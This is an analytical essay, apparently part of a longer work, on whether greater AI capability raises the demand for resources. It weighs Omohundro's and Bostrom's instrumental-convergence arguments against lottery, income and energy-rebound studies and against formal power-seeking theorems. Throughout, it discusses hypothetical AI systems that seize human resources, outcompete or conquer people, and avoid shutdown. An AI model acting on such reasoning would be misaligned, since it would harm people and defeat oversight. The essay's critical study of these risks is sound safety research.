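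Something similar can happen with intelligence. Rawls believed that people generally enjoy activities more when they use skills they have developed, and still more as the activities become more complex. He called this the Aristotelian principle. It would explain why people study chess openings or dead languages far more than is useful to them.

Human wealth-seeking is an unreliable guide to agents in general because it can stem from motives that other agents may not share. A man who keeps accumulating money may have further uses for it, but he may also have grown fond of the money or want to be richer than his brother. If an agent had no human feelings about money or status, only the further uses would give it a reason to keep accumulating.

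An expected-utility maximiser whose goals do not mention money can't become a miser unless its goals change, because it values money only for what money is likely to bring. Training might not separate ends from means so cleanly in real AI systems. If developers repeatedly rewarded a system for gaining resources during its tasks, it might come to want resources for their own sake. Simmel's account makes this easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that it will happen, since he was describing people in modern cities.

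### Lottery winners

If wealth were purely a means, people would want only as much as their plans required, though those plans can grow. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, which criticises Rawls, points out that he treats a plan of life as a mosaic of smaller plans that people fulfil separately. Someone who has paid for a house may next want a boat. To find out how hard people with plenty of money try to get more, researchers need cases in which chance made some people richer than others.

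In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied 200,937 Swedes who had played one of three lotteries between the ages of 21 and 64. They compared people who had the same chance of winning a given amount. For example, in a lottery that raises money for Sweden's Social Democratic Party, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. Most prizes were small, but almost 1,500 were worth a million kronor (about $140,000) or more.

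Winners' annual earnings before tax fell by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average, for every million kronor won. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. For each million kronor, the working week shortened by 1.3 hours and the proportion of people with significant earnings fell by two percentage points. The response was modest, since a million kronor was worth about five years' average earnings. Winners were no more likely than others to change occupation or employer, and their income from self-employment also fell, which one would not expect if they were using the windfall as capital to make more money.

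Americans respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to follow people who won state lotteries between 1999 and 2016. An extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's annual earnings by about $2.30. The reduction was $1.30 among the quarter of households with the lowest incomes before the win and $3.10 among the quarter with the highest. They also estimated that for each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, a household on average earns 50 cents less, pays 10 cents less tax on its earnings and spends 60 cents more.

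People who wanted as much money as possible would not have cut their earnings. The winners still valued extra money, since most Swedish winners kept working and the Americans saved most of their winnings for later years. But they had come to value it less relative to other things they wanted, especially time. Both studies are therefore evidence against the idea that anyone who values a general-purpose means will pursue it without limit.

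These findings are harder to apply to machines. The lottery winners slowed down partly because work is tiring and free time is pleasant, and an AI system may not value free time. A system with a single open-ended goal would have no competing goal to make it slow down, but one that had several goals, or for which each hour of earning had some disadvantage, might ease off as the winners did. The studies also concern people who received money. Researchers can't assign intelligence by lottery, so they have to compare people who already differ in ability.

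### Whether intelligent people become rich

Intelligent people tend to earn more. Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) used a long-running survey of American baby boomers and found that each additional IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year, holding various other factors constant. According to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, which reproduces his data, the survey tracked 7,403 people over 25 years, and the correlation between test scores and later income was 0.30. Differences in scores therefore account for about 9 per cent of the variance in income.

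The result for wealth was different. People with below-average scores were about as wealthy as higher-scoring people in similar circumstances, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). Some very intelligent people had also got into financial difficulty.

This is weak evidence that intelligence gives people little reason to gather resources. If people in "similar circumstances" have similar incomes, the comparison leaves out any wealth that intelligence brings through higher pay. Wealth also excludes money people have already spent. A woman who earns $5,000 a year more than her neighbour and spends it on music lessons for her children will be no richer, but unlike a miser, she has used the money as a means.

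Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, asked how able high earners are, using the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory test for military service. Ability rose strongly with wages overall, but above €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one person in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The researchers had expected a plateau because they thought social background and early advantages, which tend to accumulate, matter more than ability for reaching the very top.

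The University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of this research took place, cautions that the study covered only cognitive skills among men in Sweden. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* contradicts the study, finding that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the average earnings of people with a given ability or the average ability of people with given earnings. Until someone explains the disagreement, the plateau is an interesting result but too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

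Even if the plateau is real, great ability could still help people get rich. Suppose that 20,000 people in a population of a million are extremely able, and that one in 100 of them makes a fortune, compared with one in 1,000 of the other 980,000. There would then be 200 extremely able rich people and 980 others. Only about 17 per cent of the rich would be extremely able, even though great ability made a fortune ten times as likely, because the rest of the population is 49 times as large as the extremely able group.

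### From differences between people to very different minds

All these studies compare people with one another, and people are alike in ways that machines need not be. Each person has one body, 24 hours in a day and a brain much like everyone else's. When a group varies little in some quality, other causes explain most of the differences in how its members perform, even if the quality is very important. Height would explain little about results in a basketball league if the tallest player were only two centimetres taller than the shortest.

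If the spread of ability were five times as wide, while the effect of each point on income and all the other causes of income differences stayed the same, Zagorsky's correlation between ability and income would rise from 0.30 to 0.84. But the effect of each point might change. It would shrink if ability stops raising income above a certain level, and it could grow if a very able machine could run as thousands of copies, each doing a different job.

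Human incomes also reflect institutions designed for people. Employers pay by the hour, parents leave houses to their children, and the law lets a person of any ability own property. A machine with no legal right to own anything would have to gather resources through its owners, through people it persuaded, or by breaking the law. The higher pay of intelligent people and the weak link between IQ and wealth among Americans are therefore weak evidence about whether a highly capable machine would become rich.

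### What follows for AI

The comparison with money supports a modest form of the third premise. People with very different lives have some reason to want money, and agents with very different goals have the same sort of reason to want better judgement, if getting it doesn't take too many resources.

The resemblance to money does not support the fourth premise. Two things can both be useful for almost any goal without one creating a desire for the other. Health is also on Rawls's list, but it doesn't follow that healthier people must want more money. Whether an agent wants more resources as it becomes more able depends on what the extra ability lets it do with them, and this would be true even if ability were nothing like money.

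Analogies with human character are unreliable because human behavior depends on motives that developers may or may not reproduce in machines. A miser's greed does not show that machines will be greedy, nor do the lottery winners' shorter hours show that machines will stop acquiring resources once they have enough. A desire for money also does not determine how far an agent will go to get it. Thorstad, for example, wants money but is unwilling to rob a bank.

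Money depends on institutions, which is a more specific reason to be careful with the word "resources". An AI system that relies on money needs people to keep accepting its payments, so it has some reason to keep their trust, or at least to avoid being caught deceiving them. Electricity and processors under its own control would keep working whether or not anyone trusted it. Evidence that an AI system tries to earn money would therefore be less worrying than evidence that it tries to secure hardware nobody else can switch off, even if both served the same final goal.

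## Whether greater ability raises or lowers the demand for resources

Greater ability changes an agent's demand for resources in two opposite ways. The agent needs less to achieve a given result, so it may want fewer resources. But it can also do more with each extra unit, which makes extra units more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on what the agent wants and what it has to give up to get more.

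### Four examples with invented numbers

Suppose the sand counter estimates the number of grains by weighing buckets. As in ordinary sampling, the precision of the estimate grows with the square root of the number of buckets. It also grows with the counter's ability:

precision = ability × √buckets

If the counter needs a precision of 10 and has an ability of 1, it must weigh 100 buckets. If its ability doubles to 2, it needs only 25. The goal is capped at a precision of 10, so a 26th bucket would be useless even if it were free.

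Now suppose that a buyer pays $10 for every unit of precision, without limit, and that each bucket costs $1. With an ability of 1, the counter does best by weighing 25 buckets, which bring in $50. With an ability of 2, it does best with 100, because the 100th bucket brings in just over a dollar and the 101st would bring in just under. In general,

best number of buckets = (5 × ability ÷ price)²

If the price of a bucket also falls to 50 cents, the best number rises to 400.

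An agent with a capped goal may be unsure of reaching it. Suppose that an agent will get $100 if it finds a ring lost at sea, and has to book a search boat in advance at $1 an hour. If the boat searches at random,

P(success) = 1 − e^(−ability × hours)

where e is about 2.718. The agent does best by booking ln(100 × ability ÷ price) ÷ ability hours, where ln is the natural logarithm. With an ability of 1, that is 4.6 hours, for a 99 per cent chance of success. With an ability of 2, it is only 2.65 hours, for a 99.5 per cent chance. But if the price drops to one cent, the abler agent books 4.95 hours, more than the less able agent booked at a dollar.

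The increase in the last step comes entirely from the lower price. At one cent an hour, the less able agent would have booked 9.2 hours, so doubling its ability still reduces demand by nearly half. The price has to fall by 98 per cent before the more able agent wants as much boat time as the less able one did at a dollar.

At very low levels of ability, improvement instead raises the demand for resources. With an ability of 0.01, an hour of searching is worth no more than the dollar it costs, so the agent books nothing. With an ability of 0.027, it books about 37 hours, and as its ability rises further, it books fewer. An agent that becomes just able enough to attempt something may therefore want far more resources than before, even if its goal is capped.

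Finally, ability can replace a resource one for one. Suppose an agent can do some analysis itself for free or buy it at $1 an hour, and *T* hours of analysis are worth 20 × √*T* dollars to it. At that price, it wants 100 hours in total. If it can do 30 of them itself, it buys 70. If its ability doubles and it can do 60, it buys 40. Greater ability reduces what the agent buys even though its goal is open-ended, since more analysis is always better for it.

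| Example | Resources wanted at first | After ability doubles | After ability doubles and the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precision | 100 buckets | 25 | 25 |
| Payment for every unit of precision | 25 buckets | 100 | 400 |
| Lost ring | 4.6 hours | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Analysis done or bought | 70 hours | 40 | 340 |

When only ability changes, the fourth premise is true in the second row of the table and false in the others. If the price of resources also halves, demand rises above its starting level in the last row, but not in the first or third. So unless resources get cheaper, the premise is true for an open-ended goal only if the extra ability makes resources more productive instead of replacing them.

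### The rebound effect in energy use

Economists have argued about a similar question since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons claimed that using energy more efficiently would increase the total amount people used. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, reviews the evidence and defines the rebound effect as

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

Rebound is the share of a potential energy saving that is lost because people do more as efficiency improves. Suppose a new engine would cut a driver's monthly fuel use from 100 litres to 50 if the distance travelled stayed the same. If the driver then travels more and uses 70 litres, 20 of the 50 litres that could have been saved are lost, so the rebound is 40 per cent. If the driver uses 120 litres, it is 140 per cent. Economists call a rebound above 100 per cent backfire, and in this example it happens only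 if the driver more than doubles the distance travelled.

By the same measure, doubling ability produces no rebound in the fixed-precision example, a rebound of about 15 per cent in the search for the ring, and a rebound of 500 per cent when a buyer pays for every unit of precision. In the last case, the counter could have produced its old output by weighing 6.25 buckets instead of 25, but it weighed 100.

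In one simple model that Stern describes, the short-run rebound across an economy is

rebound = *σ* ÷ (1 − *S*)

Here *S* is energy's share of total costs, and *σ* measures how easily energy can replace labour and machinery. If energy makes up a tenth of costs, the rebound is 78 per cent when *σ* is 0.7 and 111 per cent when *σ* is 1. Some research puts *σ* between 0.6 and 1, so even this simple model leaves open whether Jevons was right.

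Estimates of the rebound also vary. Those of the direct rebound, which covers only extra use of the service that became cheaper, tend to be modest. Indirect effects, such as people using the money they save on heating to buy a flight, are harder to measure. Stern cites one paper that put the total rebound at no more than 60 per cent, and two more recent ones that found about 100 per cent. Historical comparisons also suggest a large effect. Developing countries today use about as much energy per unit of income as rich countries did at the same income level, even though many of the products they buy are much more efficient. But these comparisons can't show that efficiency caused the extra use, because people may want more energy-intensive goods as they get richer. The question was still open when Stern (2025) summarised it again in *The rebound effect*.

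The gap between direct and total rebound would make sense if most individual wants are nearly capped. A family with a warm house has little use for more heating, but it can spend the money it saves on other things. An AI system with one capped goal would have no other goal to use its saved resources for.

Stern's review includes a theoretical result that efficiency improvements in the energy industry itself are especially likely to increase total energy use, because they make energy cheaper for everyone. Similarly, an AI agent that gets better at obtaining resources is more likely to increase its resource use than one that only gets better at using what it has.

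Rebound can also raise the total use of computing without any AI system wanting more of it. If a better model completes a task with half the computation, customers may give it three times as many tasks. The extra demand comes from the customers' goals, so a growing number of data centres is poor evidence for the fourth premise, which is about AI systems' own reasons.

### Why Omohundro and Bostrom expect demand to rise

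In his 2008 talk, Omohundro named space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as basic resources that help with almost all goals. His 2013 essay treats acquiring resources and using them efficiently as separate drives. The chess robot would improve its search algorithm because it spends resources on the improvement once and benefits for the rest of its existence. It would also move resources between its parts until an extra unit did as much good in one part as in any other.

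Omohundro does not ask whether the drive for efficiency might weaken the drive to acquire resources. It probably wouldn't for his chess robot, whose goal is to win as many games as possible, because a better algorithm lets the robot win more games with each additional processor. A robot with the goal of winning only one match might need fewer processors after the same improvement.

He also argues that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from getting them first. An agent might therefore claim resources before it knows whether it will need them. Since most resources are in space, he expects such systems to try to explore it and reach each region before anyone else.

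Bostrom thinks that even a machine with no social life would have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run its mind, because advanced technology would make resources both more useful and easier to acquire. He is responding to the objection that people gather far more than they need partly for status, friends and mates, so such a machine might be content with enough computing power for its mind and perhaps a virtual world.

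Matter and energy would be more useful because mature technology could turn them to almost any purpose. A superintelligence could use them to run faster or for longer, create new lives, or build backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Greater ability can therefore raise the demand for resources, since better technology lets the agent get more out of each unit.

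Self-reproducing spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes, would make distant resources easier to acquire. A probe would land somewhere, build copies of itself from local material and send them on. By designing and launching one successful probe, an agent could eventually reach a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lived there. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do this. It could use distant matter to defend the planet and to build computers that worked out how to run it better.

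Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose that sending a probe 100 million years from now will use 1 unit of resources and bring in 2, and that the agent values anything so far away at a billionth of its present worth. This discount shrinks the value of the resources used and the resources gained by the same factor, so the probe is still worth sending when the time comes.

Bostrom's case is strong for open-ended goals. Once an agent with a capped goal has what it wants, finding more uses for matter helps only by making it more certain that it has it and will keep it. A lower price also raises its demand much less. When a buyer pays for every unit of precision, a tenfold fall in the price of buckets multiplies demand by 100. In the search for the ring, a tenfold fall in the price of boat time makes the abler agent book only about 1.15 more hours. It would not book 100 hours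 until the price fell to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ dollars.

The demand for boat time grows so slowly because each hour removes the same proportion of the remaining doubt. Other kinds of doubt may be harder to reduce. If the agent had to double its total effort each time it wanted to halve its doubt, a hundredfold fall in price would make it want about ten times as much. How tightly a capped goal limits acquisition therefore depends on how hard the agent's doubt is to reduce, and this may be very hard for an agent guarding something against unknown dangers.

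### What resources cost an agent that wants only paperclips

Boat time is a cost to the agent because it could spend the money on something else. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has no other use for money, so once it has made them it can keep checking its work. Bostrom says it could keep acquiring resources for these checks without limit if there were "no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

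Arbital makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to keep one button pressed. If its plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it may be able to raise that to 99.99 per cent by using up one more star. In general, an agent will use every joule it can get if, for every plan it might adopt, there is another plan that uses one more joule and is at least slightly better.

Such an agent stops only if acquiring resources makes it worse off by its own standards. This could happen because acquiring them would damage another of its goals, or because its designers penalize it for affecting the world too much. The lottery winners who reduced their hours, for example, wanted free time as well as money.

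Risk can also make acquisition unattractive. Suppose the paperclip agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. Perfect certainty would add only 0.001 to its expected utility. If seizing a factory to make better inspection equipment carried more than a 0.1 per cent chance that people would retaliate by melting the paperclips, the agent would do better to leave the factory alone. It might still acquire things at lower risk, for example by borrowing a microscope. This restraint depends on people being able to retaliate, so it would weaken as the agent became better at avoiding or defeating them.

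Arbital accepts that some agents would take only the minimum they needed, but only if they had a goal they could meet within a limited region with limited effort, and also faced a penalty for side effects. It argues that most possible goals lack this combination, so engineers would have to create it on purpose and might fail. The claim about most possible goals depends on how one counts them, which mathematicians have tried to make precise. In the search for the ring, though, a cap and an ordinary price were enough to keep demand low. Agents that care about several things will usually face a similar tradeoff, because resources they use for one goal are not available for the others.

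Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish having more options from acquiring them. If an agent gains options without giving anything up, the best result it can expect can't get worse. This is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem about free information. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response. They conclude that ability alone does not establish a universal tendency to accumulate resources. That is right, although it leaves open how common the tendency would be among systems that can acquire resources easily and safely.

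Bostrom would probably agree with much of this, since he says that agents without the technology to gather resources cheaply, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may often find that acquiring more resources is not worth the investment. An early AI system that had to pay market prices for its processors would be in this position. So the fourth premise could be false for moderately able systems and true for extremely able ones with the same goal.

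### Rivals

Bostrom's strongest prediction, unlimited expansion into space, is about an agent with no serious rivals. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. If an agent isn't sure whether powerful rivals exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways that he thought nobody fully understood.

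Rivals can also increase demand. Suppose two equally able agents compete for a prize worth $100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If one spends nothing, the other can win by spending a cent. When each chooses the best amount given what the other spends, both spend $25. Doubling the ability of both doesn't change their spending, because the improvements cancel out.

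If only one becomes twice as able, so that each dollar it spends counts double, both spend about $22 and the abler agent wins two times out of three. If it becomes ten times as able, both spend about $8 and it wins 91 per cent of the time. Spending is highest when the two are equally able. Winning one prize is a capped goal, but an agent with an equal rival can't save resources by becoming more able unless it pulls ahead.

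Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would rather have no rivals, because sharing the universe would leave it fewer resources for satisfying its open-ended preferences. For the same reason, they argue, several superintelligences that had agreed to share everything within reach would not want to divide it again with a newcomer. A balance of power among machines might therefore restrain each of them without leaving much for people, unless people belonged to the group or some member cared about them.

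This argument depends on open-ended preferences too. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips would not object to sharing the universe, provided it could trust the others not to take the paperclips. If it couldn't, it might want resources for defence, and its neighbours might want more in response, which could lead to an arms race among agents that each wanted very little.

### Trade and seizure

An agent that wants more resources can trade for them instead of stealing them. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have. The agent's preference among these depends on what it would have to give up to use each one.

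Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of 20,000 to get the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of 20 to get the video.

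The example compares trading with having no contact. If the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, so it would gain more from theft unless stealing used more than 9,990 joules. The better the AI becomes at using energy, the more it can do with the energy that people use to live and work.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about history. Europeans who reached a new continent could gain from trading with the people who lived there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would help both sides, but not that the stronger side will prefer exchange to conquest or that the weaker side will earn enough to live on.

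Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes some people's expectation that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. It argues that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that was collecting all of it, sparing Earth's share would be like Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, sending someone $77.18, which he doesn't do. The comparison counts against the claim that abundance alone protects people, but it would not apply to an AI that cared about people even slightly, since even slight concern might justify so small a sacrifice.

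Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test to Earth. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs resources at the start but eventually returns them all, as solar panels do with the energy used to make them. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region has no reason to refuse a cheap lunch there. This holds even if the agent has better opportunities elsewhere, because it can take those as well. On their figures, each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores about ten times that much per square metre. Anyone arguing that an indifferent machine would leave Earth alone would have to show that collecting this energy would use more resources than it yielded.

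J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were partly answering them, accept that their idealised agent would trade and cooperate as long as this brought in more resources than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect this only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Hall and Waser are therefore probably right about machines that still need factories, electricians and customers, and that could lose all of them by cheating.

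Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this condition into a formula. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than they were before AI only if

share people need < AI's dependence on people + cost people can impose

The share people need is whatever would make them as well off as before. Dependence is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human cooperation. The last term is the fraction it would lose if bargaining broke down and people fought back.

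Suppose people need 10 per cent of the resources. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without people, there is room for a deal. If it would lose only 4 per cent, a deal requires that people be able to destroy more than another 6 per cent. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, because machines take over more of the work and any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller part of a growing output. The model does not prove this, and the AI might continue to depend on people if new tasks kept appearing that only they could do.

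Even when a deal is possible, people may not get much from it. An AI with enough bargaining power would pay them only enough to keep them working. If it could buy the same help from several groups, they would undercut one another until each group got no more than it would have had without a deal. Competition among AI systems for human help would raise people's pay, but not above the value of that help. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

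Peaceful competition could also leave people worse off. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But he makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned directly into more computing. AI systems, or their owners, might then outbid people for the energy and land needed to grow food. So a system could do serious harm by buying things, even if it obeyed the law and respected property rights.

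How much people have to fear from losing their leverage over an AI depends on whether its goals are open-ended. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. The model's most demanding result is that an AI that no longer needed people would keep them as well off as before only if it shared their interests almost perfectly. This follows only if, as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni assumes this, citing Omohundro and Bostrom for part of the assumption. The result therefore shows what would follow from a strong form of the fourth premise, but gives no independent reason to believe that premise.

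## What can be proved about agents whose goals are unknown

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources. Other researchers have tried to prove this by working out what an observer can predict about an agent if the observer knows what the agent can do but not what it wants.

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. Door A has one outcome behind it, and door B has three, from which the agent can pick its favourite. The agent knows how much it values each of the four outcomes, but an observer doesn't, so he treats the values as independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent opens door B with probability 3/4.

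The observer can also calculate the expected value of the best outcome behind each door. The highest of *n* such random numbers is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) on average, so the expected value is 1/2 behind door A and 3/4 behind door B. The probability that the agent opens door B is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. If door A had two outcomes behind it, that probability would be 3/5, but the expected value behind door B would still be 3/4.

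### Power and intelligence

The expected value behind a door measures an agent's power, meaning how well placed it is to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Legg and Hutter measured intelligence by averaging one agent's performance over many environments. A measure of power instead averages over many goals from a single position in one environment. An agent can therefore have a lot of one and little of the other, as a brilliant planner in a locked cell has a lot of intelligence but little power.

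Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formula. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building, and receives a reward in each. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes its patience, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ to the power of *t* times its full value. If *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, discounted in this way, and *R*(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, then

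power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average runs over the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor at the front turns the total into an average reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

If the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it picks, the formula gives the same figures as before, 1/2 behind door A and 3/4 behind door B. An agent that someone has switched off also scores 1/2, because with random values even an agent with no choices gets an average outcome. The formula also assumes that the agent uses its position as well as possible, so the fool's shipping company counts as a powerful position even if he is about to ruin it.

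### Counting goals

The uniform random numbers in the door example were chosen only for convenience. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on them by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning them to different states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. Whatever the rewards are, the highest is behind door B in 18 of these and behind door A in six.

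They compare this to a vote. Door B is better for "most" goals if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many reassignments of those rewards favour B as favour A. This is a weak sense of "most", because it allows ties. If an agent wants just one of the four outcomes and is indifferent between the others, three reassignments favour B and one favours A. If it dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest, one reassignment favours B and the other three are ties.

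If door A is better for a goal, swapping the reward behind A with the reward of one fixed outcome behind B gives a new goal for which B is better. Different goals remain different after the swap, so B is better for at least as many goals as A is, and the other outcomes behind B can only increase B's share. In general, if the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set in some other way, the first action is best for most goals.

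The main theorem concerns extremely patient agents, which care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. For most goals, such an agent does best by heading for the larger set of possible long-run outcomes. Researchers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, which is a very small set. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game *Pac-Man*. If moving left means death and other moves lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes, staying alive is better for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's usual score.

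This result is less specific to shutdown than it seems. By the same reasoning, most goals are best served by not staying forever on any particular spot on the floor. The difference is that a robot can cross that spot on its way elsewhere, but it can't do anything after a permanent shutdown.

Turner and colleagues did not prove that agents accumulate resources. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to do so at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from other agents. They also warn that some of the reassigned goals may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

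Agents do not always choose the more powerful position, even in this framework. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of agents. Numbers like these could arise if a short road led to two outcomes and a long road led to the same two plus one more. The long road offers more power, but only agents that like the extra outcome best have a reason to take it. Power measures how much agents gain on average, which can differ from how many of them gain.

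### A universe made of digits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources explicitly. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of how much it values the state of each. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions. Resources make more actions possible and never rule any out. Some actions use resources up, and others produce more. The agent knows exactly what every action will do.

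In the simplest example, each region is a row of digits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a digit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose the agent starts with no energy, wants as many 1s as possible in a region that reads 0000, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region that reads 1010. Using only its own region, it could burn two digits and flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns the four neighbouring digits instead, it can flip all four of its own and end with four 1s. If people live in the neighbouring region and want it to read 1010, they lose everything, even though the agent is not hostile to them.

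The general theorem has two conditions. Taking resources from a region must yield at least as much as it uses, and the resources must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. If both hold and the agent is indifferent to the region, every one of its best strategies involves taking something from it. This remains true if the agent cares about the region only a little. In the example, the digits next door are worth two extra 1s, so the agent would still take something if the state of that region could change its utility by less than 2. Stronger concern might stop it.

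The second condition excludes some capped goals. If the region the agent cares about already reads 1111, the agent gains nothing by burning the neighbours' digits. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its work because it has doubts. The agent in this model knows everything, so the model leaves out this reason why an agent with a capped goal might want more resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also admit that real regions affect one another directly and that no real algorithm could be a perfect maximiser. The model is still useful because it shows sceptics which conditions to dispute.

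### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney wanted a more general result that did not assume that rewards add up over time or that the universe is divided into regions. His agents face a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes, and they may value those outcomes in any way. He calls an agent random if it maximises expected utility and the observer has no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another. The observer also rules out no combination of utilities in advance, except indifference between all the outcomes.

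A random agent chooses between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means.

| Sense of "more powerful" | What the agent can do | Strongest convergence that always holds |
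|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything it could do in the other position, and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | Improve on the other position in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Something more, once one relabels the outcomes | Weak |

To illustrate inclusion, suppose one position lets the agent have outcome 1 or 2, and another lets it have outcome 1, 2 or 3. If no two outcomes are equally good, outcome 3 is best for one random agent in three, and that agent chooses the larger set. The others can get their best outcome from either position, so they are indifferent between the two. If they toss a coin, half of them also choose the larger set, bringing the total to two agents in three.

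Interiority is the sense that fits general-purpose resources. Suppose an agent can aim for any of three outcomes and gets the one it aims for half the time, and each of the others 25 per cent of the time. With more money, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time and get each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the money raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85, so it would accept a 26 per cent risk of ending up with the worst outcome to get the money. Other agents would gain different amounts, but every agent with any preference among the outcomes would gain something, so a random agent would take the money with probability 1.

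Tarsney argues that survival, too, usually makes an agent more powerful in one of these senses, provided the agent could survive, do nothing, and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information never makes an agent less powerful, as in Good's theorem. He is more hesitant about resources, because few real resources help with every goal. Money, for example, would not help someone who wanted to live in poverty.

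The two doors are an example of permuted inclusion. They share no outcomes, so door B does not include door A, but it would if one relabelled the outcomes. Permuted inclusion was enough to predict the agent's choice three times out of four, but in some cases it doesn't allow any prediction. Suppose going up gives a red prize with probability 1/2, green with 1/3 and blue with 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives red with probability 1/3, green with 1/2 and blue with 1/6. The second gives red with probability 1/6, green with 2/3 and blue with 1/6.

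Swapping red and green turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down offers more options. Yet agents are equally likely to go up or down. Every agent goes up if it prefers red to green and down if it prefers green, so the extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

### Choices that power does not rank

Most real decisions involve a trade-off, where each position offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every pair of positions can always predict what random agents will do. For example, one device lets an agent rule out any one of four outcomes and leaves the others equally likely. A second device lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

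An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other three is certain to be satisfied if it takes the first device, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one of the four has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first device and a 1/2 chance with the second. Which device agents choose therefore depends on whether they are easy or hard to please, which an observer who knows nothing about their goals doesn't know.

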